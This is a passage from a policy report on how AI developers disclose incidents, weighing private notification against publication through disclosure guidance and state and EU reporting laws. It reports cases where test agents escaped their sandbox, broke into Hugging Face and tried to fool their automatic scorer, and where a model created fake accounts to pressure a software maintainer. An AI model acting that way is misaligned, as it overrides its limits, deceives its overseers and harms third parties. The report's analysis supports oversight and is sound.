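Officials had no comparable routine for the behaviour of the agents, and the American response described by Axios came from prosecutors. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents. The subpoena came just before OpenAI's full report, so the earlier disclosures were enough to start an inquiry. The report may have helped the investigators decide what to ask for. For instance, it showed that somebody on duty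 on 27 June had advised against stopping the test, and investigators can subpoena the records of that decision and the missing prompt.

Private reporting alone probably wouldn't have produced this scrutiny. OpenAI's report to JFrog concerned a product flaw, and Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it when it reported the attack to law enforcement. State officials could start questioning OpenAI because it had publicly admitted that the agents were its own.

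### What the public could judge

Schneier used that admission to ask why the United States wasn't charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that a student released in 1988 and that spread out of control. He also suggested that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it would have caused an international crisis. Answering his question about responsibility requires knowing who ran the agents, what they broke into and whether anyone intended it, and OpenAI disclosed most of that in its first public admission.

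Willison drew a more technical lesson from Hugging Face's timeline, concluding in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that the best models, without added safeguards, will find a way in if one exists. The timeline's code samples make that conclusion more convincing to programmers, who can see how inventive the agents were. But Hugging Face's own summary of the lesson, that AI agents can try more routes than people and abandon failed ones faster, doesn't depend on the code.

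The fuller reports did not prevent misunderstandings. The Stack wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had escaped through a flaw, CVE-2026-66384. According to OpenAI's report, that flaw was linked to a separate attempt to plant a doctored file in OpenAI's own test systems, and the attempt played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The mistake is easy to make because the report is 37 pages long and several Artifactory flaws were involved. A short, plain summary of what each flaw did, placed at the front of the report, would have helped ordinary readers more than another page of technical events.

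JFrog's investors also benefited. In prepared remarks on its earnings call, the company discussed AI-powered attacks in general but not the incident with OpenAI. The first analyst to speak asked about the incident, and another later asked the question about self-hosted customers. Neither could have done so without the public disclosures. Ben Haim presented the incident partly as a reason to buy JFrog's cloud service, so investors still had to judge for themselves how much trouble to expect.

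### Missing indicators and missing incidents

Sceptics argue that a report without indicators of compromise teaches defenders little, and critics made the same complaint about Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. In this case the sceptics are right about one group of readers, because indicators would have helped anyone the agents had attacked without being noticed. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the affected services directly, but it could notify only those it had identified, and its report refers to one service only as "Organization 1".

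For everyone else, a list of the agents' addresses and files would have been nearly useless. OpenAI had shut down the responsible model by late July, so no future attack would come from the same source. The useful lessons concerned impossible tasks, shared passwords and alerts that staff misread, none of which has a signature that a security product can search for. Such a list is more useful in a report on a criminal group that is still active, because the group may use the same servers and tools against its next victim.

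A more serious problem is that published incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample. Agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission in May and took over a server in June. The public learned of both in August, after a later incident had harmed another company, Hugging Face, and forced a thorough investigation. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, there might have been no report. The published cases are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often AI agents escape their tests, and a lab that has published nothing may not have looked.

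## When public release beats private notification

A private warning can reach the people who have to fix a problem without reaching attackers. When it works, publishing the same details adds risk without protecting anyone. Whether it works depends on how many organisations must act, whether the sender can identify them, whether the warning would stay private, and whether the recipients would act without public pressure.

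People who handle software flaws have dealt with all four for decades. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates warnings between researchers and software makers, keeps a public guide to the subject. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, covers flaws that affect many companies at once. Most of the difficulties these guides describe come from dealing with many organisations, so an AI company will face them too, even though neither guide was written for AI companies.

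### Who has to act, and whether anyone can find them

In the simplest case, one person finds a flaw and one company can fix it, as when OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to JFrog. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes two harder cases. In the first, one company writes the fix, and the many others that built its software into their products must pass it on. In the second, many products independently contain the same mistake, and each maker has to write its own fix. CERT/CC once found one such mistake in more than 23,000 Android apps and had to deal with thousands of vendors. It says this second case is, luckily, rare.

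Such cases are probably less rare in AI. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the weaknesses attackers exploit in AI models are generally not specific to one model, and the Russian-speaking criminal described earlier tried the same trick on about thirty AI companies. Defending against a published technique may therefore require hundreds of separate repairs, whereas a flaw in one product requires a single repair that many users must install.

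Private notification also requires the sender to know whom to tell. According to CERT/CC, public disclosure may be unnecessary if a product has few users and the vendor contacts every one of them. But CERT/CC advises even vendors with well-organised customer lists to publish at least a basic announcement, because they can rarely be certain that the right person at each customer has seen the message. FIRST adds that a vendor may not know which other companies have built its software into their products.

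Strangers have an even harder time reaching the people they need to warn. CERT/CC quotes a 2016 study by Ben Stock, Giancarlo Pellegrino and Christian Rossow of large-scale warnings to the operators of vulnerable websites. The main obstacle was finding a working contact, and the researchers expected mass notification to have little effect until someone solved that problem.

Unlike those researchers, an AI developer has an account and a billing address for everyone who buys access to its models directly. It knows much less about the customers of resellers. If it has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it has no list of that model's users and cannot warn them privately.

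### Whether the warning stays private

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* illustrates how the risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations told. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting the secret out, the chance that none of them does is about 99 per cent with 10 organisations (0.999¹⁰), 90 per cent with 100, and 37 per cent with 1,000. A thousand is a realistic number, since CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors when a severe flaw appeared in Log4j, a component of a vast amount of business software, and was fairly sure that it had missed some. By the same arithmetic, the chance of keeping a secret among 1,643 organisations is about 19 per cent.

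The 1-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and real organisations differ widely. Each one also involves several people, and the risk of a leak grows with every week of waiting. CERT/CC thinks shortening the period of silence protects more reliably than trimming the list of vendors, because leaving out a vendor leaves its customers exposed. It is wary of telling deployers early, partly out of fairness, since a company that warns one large cloud provider has to explain why it didn't warn another. CERT/CC says that when the question of who knows what becomes complicated enough, a leak is certain and "you might as well go public".

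Secrecy can also fail when nobody leaks. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* stresses that an agreement to stay silent binds only those who made it, so anyone else who notices the flaw can publish or use it. Intelligence services can break into the systems that hold private reports, a risk that also worried the experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted.

Private notification no longer helps once the details have leaked, as happened with PHP2Shell a day before the planned fix. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* advises everyone involved to publish whatever advice they have immediately, since even a bare acknowledgement helps deployers adjust. A company that sends a private warning would therefore do well to write a public version the same day, in case the details leak.

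### Whether recipients act without an audience

FIRST recounts two cases in which software makers left a known weakness unfixed for years. In 1999 djbdns, a program that looks up the addresses of internet sites, introduced a protection against forged answers. People stressed its importance on public mailing lists, but many competing programs still lacked it in 2008, when somebody demonstrated a practical attack. The protection then spread widely. The other weakness, httpoxy, affected software that runs websites. According to FIRST, someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how many products had it until 2016, when someone found an exploit in use. The investigation added 14 entries to the standard catalogue of flaws.

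These cases give only limited support for publicity. The information about djbdns was public all along, but it took a working demonstration of the attack to get the other makers to act. Such a demonstration is also what most helps attackers who couldn't have built one themselves. FIRST chose both examples to illustrate poor communication between vendors, so they can't show how often a private warning is enough.

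A third example in FIRST's guidelines comes closer to a comparison. In June 2015 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed a mistake that they didn't recognise as a security flaw until May 2016. Companies that had installed the whole new version were safe eleven months before companies that copied only the changes labelled as security fixes. CERT/CC also says that customers are far less likely to install a fix if the vendor doesn't mention the flaw behind it. A company can withhold the method of attack, but if it also conceals the flaw, many customers will put off the update because updating takes effort and they want a reason to do it.

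The possibility of publication also gives private warnings much of their force. Under CERT/CC's guidance, a vendor counts as unresponsive if it has been silent for at least two weeks and either an agreed date has passed or six weeks have gone by since its last reply. The person who reported the flaw may then publish, preferably after sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead. CERT/CC notes that hard-to-reach vendors "often become less so" after this has happened to them once or twice. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92 per cent followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4 per cent published everything immediately. Vendors know that researchers who coordinate can still publish in the end, whereas a confidential report to a government office carries no such threat.

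### An example with 5,000 deployers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a flaw affects 5,000 deployers. A private notice leads 800 of them to protect themselves, and the other 4,200 each face a 2 per cent risk of a break-in, so attackers breach 84. Public release informs more attackers and doubles the risk to 4 per cent, but it leads 3,000 deployers to act. Attackers breach 80 of the remaining 2,000.

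Public release wins by four break-ins, which is too small a margin to rely on. It would lose if 57 per cent acted instead of 60. The general rule is easy to derive. Let *p* be the share of deployers that a private notice protects, *a* the share that act after publication, and *m* the number by which publication multiplies the risk to everyone else. Publication leads to fewer break-ins when *m* × (1 − *a*) is less than 1 − *p*, or

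*a* > 1 − (1 − *p*) / *m*

The 2 per cent has dropped out, so a company can choose a channel without knowing how likely an attack is, though it still needs some idea of the other quantities. The table applies the rule to several cases.

| Situation | Protected by private notice | Publication multiplies risk by | Share that must act for publication to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 16% | 2 | More than 58% |
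| Attackers already know the flaw | 16% | 1 | More than 16% |
| The report includes working code | 16% | 5 | More than 83% |
| Five labs affected, four act on a private notice | 80% | 2 | All five |
| Five labs affected, all act on a private notice | 100% | 2 | Impossible |

If only five labs have the flaw, and all five respond to a phone call, publication adds risk without adding protection. If one lab ignores the call, publication is worthwhile only if it shames that lab into acting. A company that expects the lab to ignore press coverage too should not publish.

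These figures assume that the private notice stays private. If it goes to 800 deployers, each with CERT/CC's 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 55 per cent. If a leak doubles the risk to the other 4,200 and warns none of them, the expected number of break-ins under private notification rises from 84 to about 130. Publication would then lead to fewer break-ins if more than 35 per cent act. A real leak would warn some defenders too, so the true threshold is between 35 and 58 per cent.

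The rule treats all deployers alike, but the ones that act are likely to be those with security staff. Also, people usually don't know *a*. JFrog gave no figure for the Artifactory fix, although it was better placed to know than an AI lab describing a technique would be.

### Private routes in 2026

An attack technique has no single vendor that can fix it, as a flaw in a product does. The closest equivalent is the group of companies that build the leading models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A member that learns of a jailbreak can test whether it works on its own models, block it, and search for accounts belonging to the same attacker. The group is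 small enough to keep a secret, but it didn't include Hugging Face or the thousands of businesses that run models made by others.

CERT/CC says that when a case involves many vendors, private notices and separate vendor announcements may not raise enough awareness. It recommends bringing in a trusted third party, such as CISA or CERT/CC itself, which can help notify vendors, analyse the flaw and spread the warning. However, these coordinators cannot force anyone to install anything on a private company's servers.

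Other parts of government have considerable power, but companies may hesitate to call on it. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Techdirt reported that a jailbreak had prompted the controls and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about it. A private report can evidently have drastic effects without being published, and it can come from someone other than the company concerned. But a lab that saw this happen might be less willing to report jailbreaks of its own models to the same officials.

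### What regulators receive and whom they may tell

Incident reports that developers file under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety. The list does not include AI companies or deployers. A developer that reports a technique to California has therefore satisfied the law without warning others who could be attacked the same way.

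Under the statute, members of the public as well as developers can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. That could matter because companies don't always notice problems themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

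New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's 15 days. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

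New York's reports will be confidential too. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, they are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office may weigh trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security when it passes them on. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. That may help researchers count incidents, but it won't help a deployer that needs to change something this week.

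The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two states' laws. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws also restrict what officials may do with companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. They argue that if such an assessment revealed something important about national security, it would be of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

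The European Union has two reporting routes, which Pustozerova and colleagues compare. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the EU's code of practice describes how. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, report under Article 73 of the AI Act, generally to national authorities. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, although the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

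Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets European officials share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They expect the AI Office to receive information useful to American public safety, and want the United States to arrange to get it. An American agency could then learn of an incident at an American company from the AI Office, which is indirect but better than not learning of it.

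### Why the laws may have missed the July 2026 incident

Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under any of the three state laws. The laws share a definition that covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm: bodily injury from stolen weights, bodily injury from loss of control, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The attack hurt nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars.

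The fourth kind requires no harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met, since the test was supposed to measure hacking in a sealed environment and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They are less sure about deception, because the agents may just have used every means available to solve the task. The increased risk of catastrophe seems to them the hardest condition to satisfy.

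METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, which strengthens the case for deception. But that finding took several weeks and access to the agents' transcripts, while the developer has to decide within days whether to report. This supports Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint that the laws require a company to know things that a report is supposed to help officials find out. The finding would still leave open the question of catastrophic risk, which a lawyer for OpenAI could answer either way.

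California's was also the only one of the three laws in force that July. If it had applied, the state would have learned very little. Arnold and Llerena say that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Bieringer and colleagues describe a similar gap in the standard international format for AI incidents, which has 29 fields for details such as who was harmed, but none for the attacker's abilities or the weakness they exploited. An official couldn't tell from such a report which other companies to warn.

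Arnold and Llerena would widen the reporting duty to include unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures, whether or not they cause harm. For most of these, they would accept a simple notice at first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the problem. They want agencies to be able to investigate and to warn vulnerable companies and the public. Such warnings would fix the biggest defect of the current system, which collects information from companies that had an incident but has no clear way to get it to companies that might have the next one. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also sees a role for Congress in setting up incident reporting, although he blames the recent failures on badly built test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented.

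### Depending on the company's willingness

Nearly every private route starts with a decision by the company that had the incident. It has to notice what happened, judge that somebody else needs to know, and accept the embarrassment and legal risk of telling them. The main weakness of private notification is that when a company doesn't warn others, usually nobody outside it knows enough to complain. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed that it told JFrog about the Artifactory flaw without warning other labs.

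Employees and outside evaluators can sometimes provide information that a company is reluctant to share. The California digest mentions reports by "covered employees", which the Illinois statute defines as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California exempts both these reports and the companies' own from public-records requests. An evaluator such as METR can learn much more than a regulator if the company's staff feel free to talk to it.

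A dispute in October 2026 raised doubts about how free they are. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

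The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers sent and what the rules allowed. A company needs rules about sensitive information, since careless sharing with an evaluator could leak the details that private notification is meant to protect. But whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who are unsure whether a message to METR is permitted now have a strong reason not to send it. Written rules that name the approved recipients, and say what staff may tell them about an incident without asking first, would remove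 some of that uncertainty.

### Publishing in stages

FIRST describes a "middle way" between telling everyone everything and telling a few people in confidence, in which a vendor announces before the fix is ready that a flaw exists. The announcement can name the product, the worst that could happen and the place where details will appear, but it leaves out the type of flaw and anything else that hints at how to exploit it. For example, on 28 April 2016 the OpenSSL project announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. Administrators had five days to work out which of their systems used OpenSSL and to arrange for somebody to be at work.

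CERT/CC is much less keen on hints. It advises "Don't tease" in *Disclosure Timing*, because a skilled person who learns that a particular feature has a flaw can often find it. This conflicts less with FIRST's advice than it seems to. FIRST's notice names a product, which may contain a million lines of code, while CERT/CC worries about rumours that point to a particular feature. The OpenSSL notice also came with a date less than a week away. AI tools that search for flaws strengthen CERT/CC's case, since a strong model may now be able to find a flaw given only a product name and five days. A vendor that wants to give notice should probably wait until the fix is finished and tested, so that it can release the fix immediately if someone else finds the flaw.

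Unlike OpenSSL, a company with an AI incident can publish many of its lessons before any fix exists, because they don't depend on the flaw. It can say that agents under test took over a shared internal server and used it to get onto the internet, and advise other labs to check what their own agents can reach. It can name the product once the vendor has released an update, and describe the attack step by step some weeks later. If only two or three products serve that purpose, readers will guess which one it was, so the early version may need to be vaguer about what the server was for.

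Britain's AI Security Institute published in stages after an incident of its own. During its hacking tests in July 2026, models acted against real people who were not involved. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The Institute first published a report on what had happened and its immediate response, then described improvements to its test environment and monitoring, and on 23 October published an investigation into why the models had behaved as they did (AISI, 2026). Readers who run such tests got the basic facts early, and the Institute had time to repair its defences and study the behaviour properly. The obvious danger is that a company publishes the first report and loses interest in the rest. Announcing the date of the next report, as OpenSSL did, makes that less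 likely.

CERT/CC gives several reasons to publish early, including evidence that attackers are already using the flaw and a vendor acting in bad faith. It also suggests publishing early when all known users have installed the fix, since waiting no longer protects anybody. For flaws that could endanger lives, CERT/CC's older guidance allows an indefinite delay until few vulnerable systems remain, but the delay is provisional and should end if attackers turn out to know about the flaw.

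### Telling different readers different things

A company can also give different readers different parts of a report. Everyone gets an account of what happened and how to guard against it, while only security firms and response teams get the indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' addresses. Attackers who see their own addresses on a public list will change them. Security firms can also load the indicators into their products, which protects customers who never read reports. FIRST asks people who write detection rules to make sure the rules don't reveal anything useful to an attacker. CERT/CC suggests marking confidential drafts with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for how widely recipients may share a document.

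The same division works for a company's description of its own alarms. Other model developers could use knowledge of what request rate triggered an investigation, and there are few enough of them to tell privately. A bank that uses the model doesn't need that number, but it does need to know that attackers were pretending to be security testers. That detail belongs in the public account because thousands of other deployers also need it and no private list would reach them.

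Giving different readers different parts of a report tends to favour well-connected organisations. A large cloud provider will be on someone's list of trusted recipients, but a regional hospital probably won't. CERT/CC raises this fairness problem but doesn't solve it. Publishers can reduce it with little downside by stating publicly that indicators exist, which organisations hold them and how deployers can request them.
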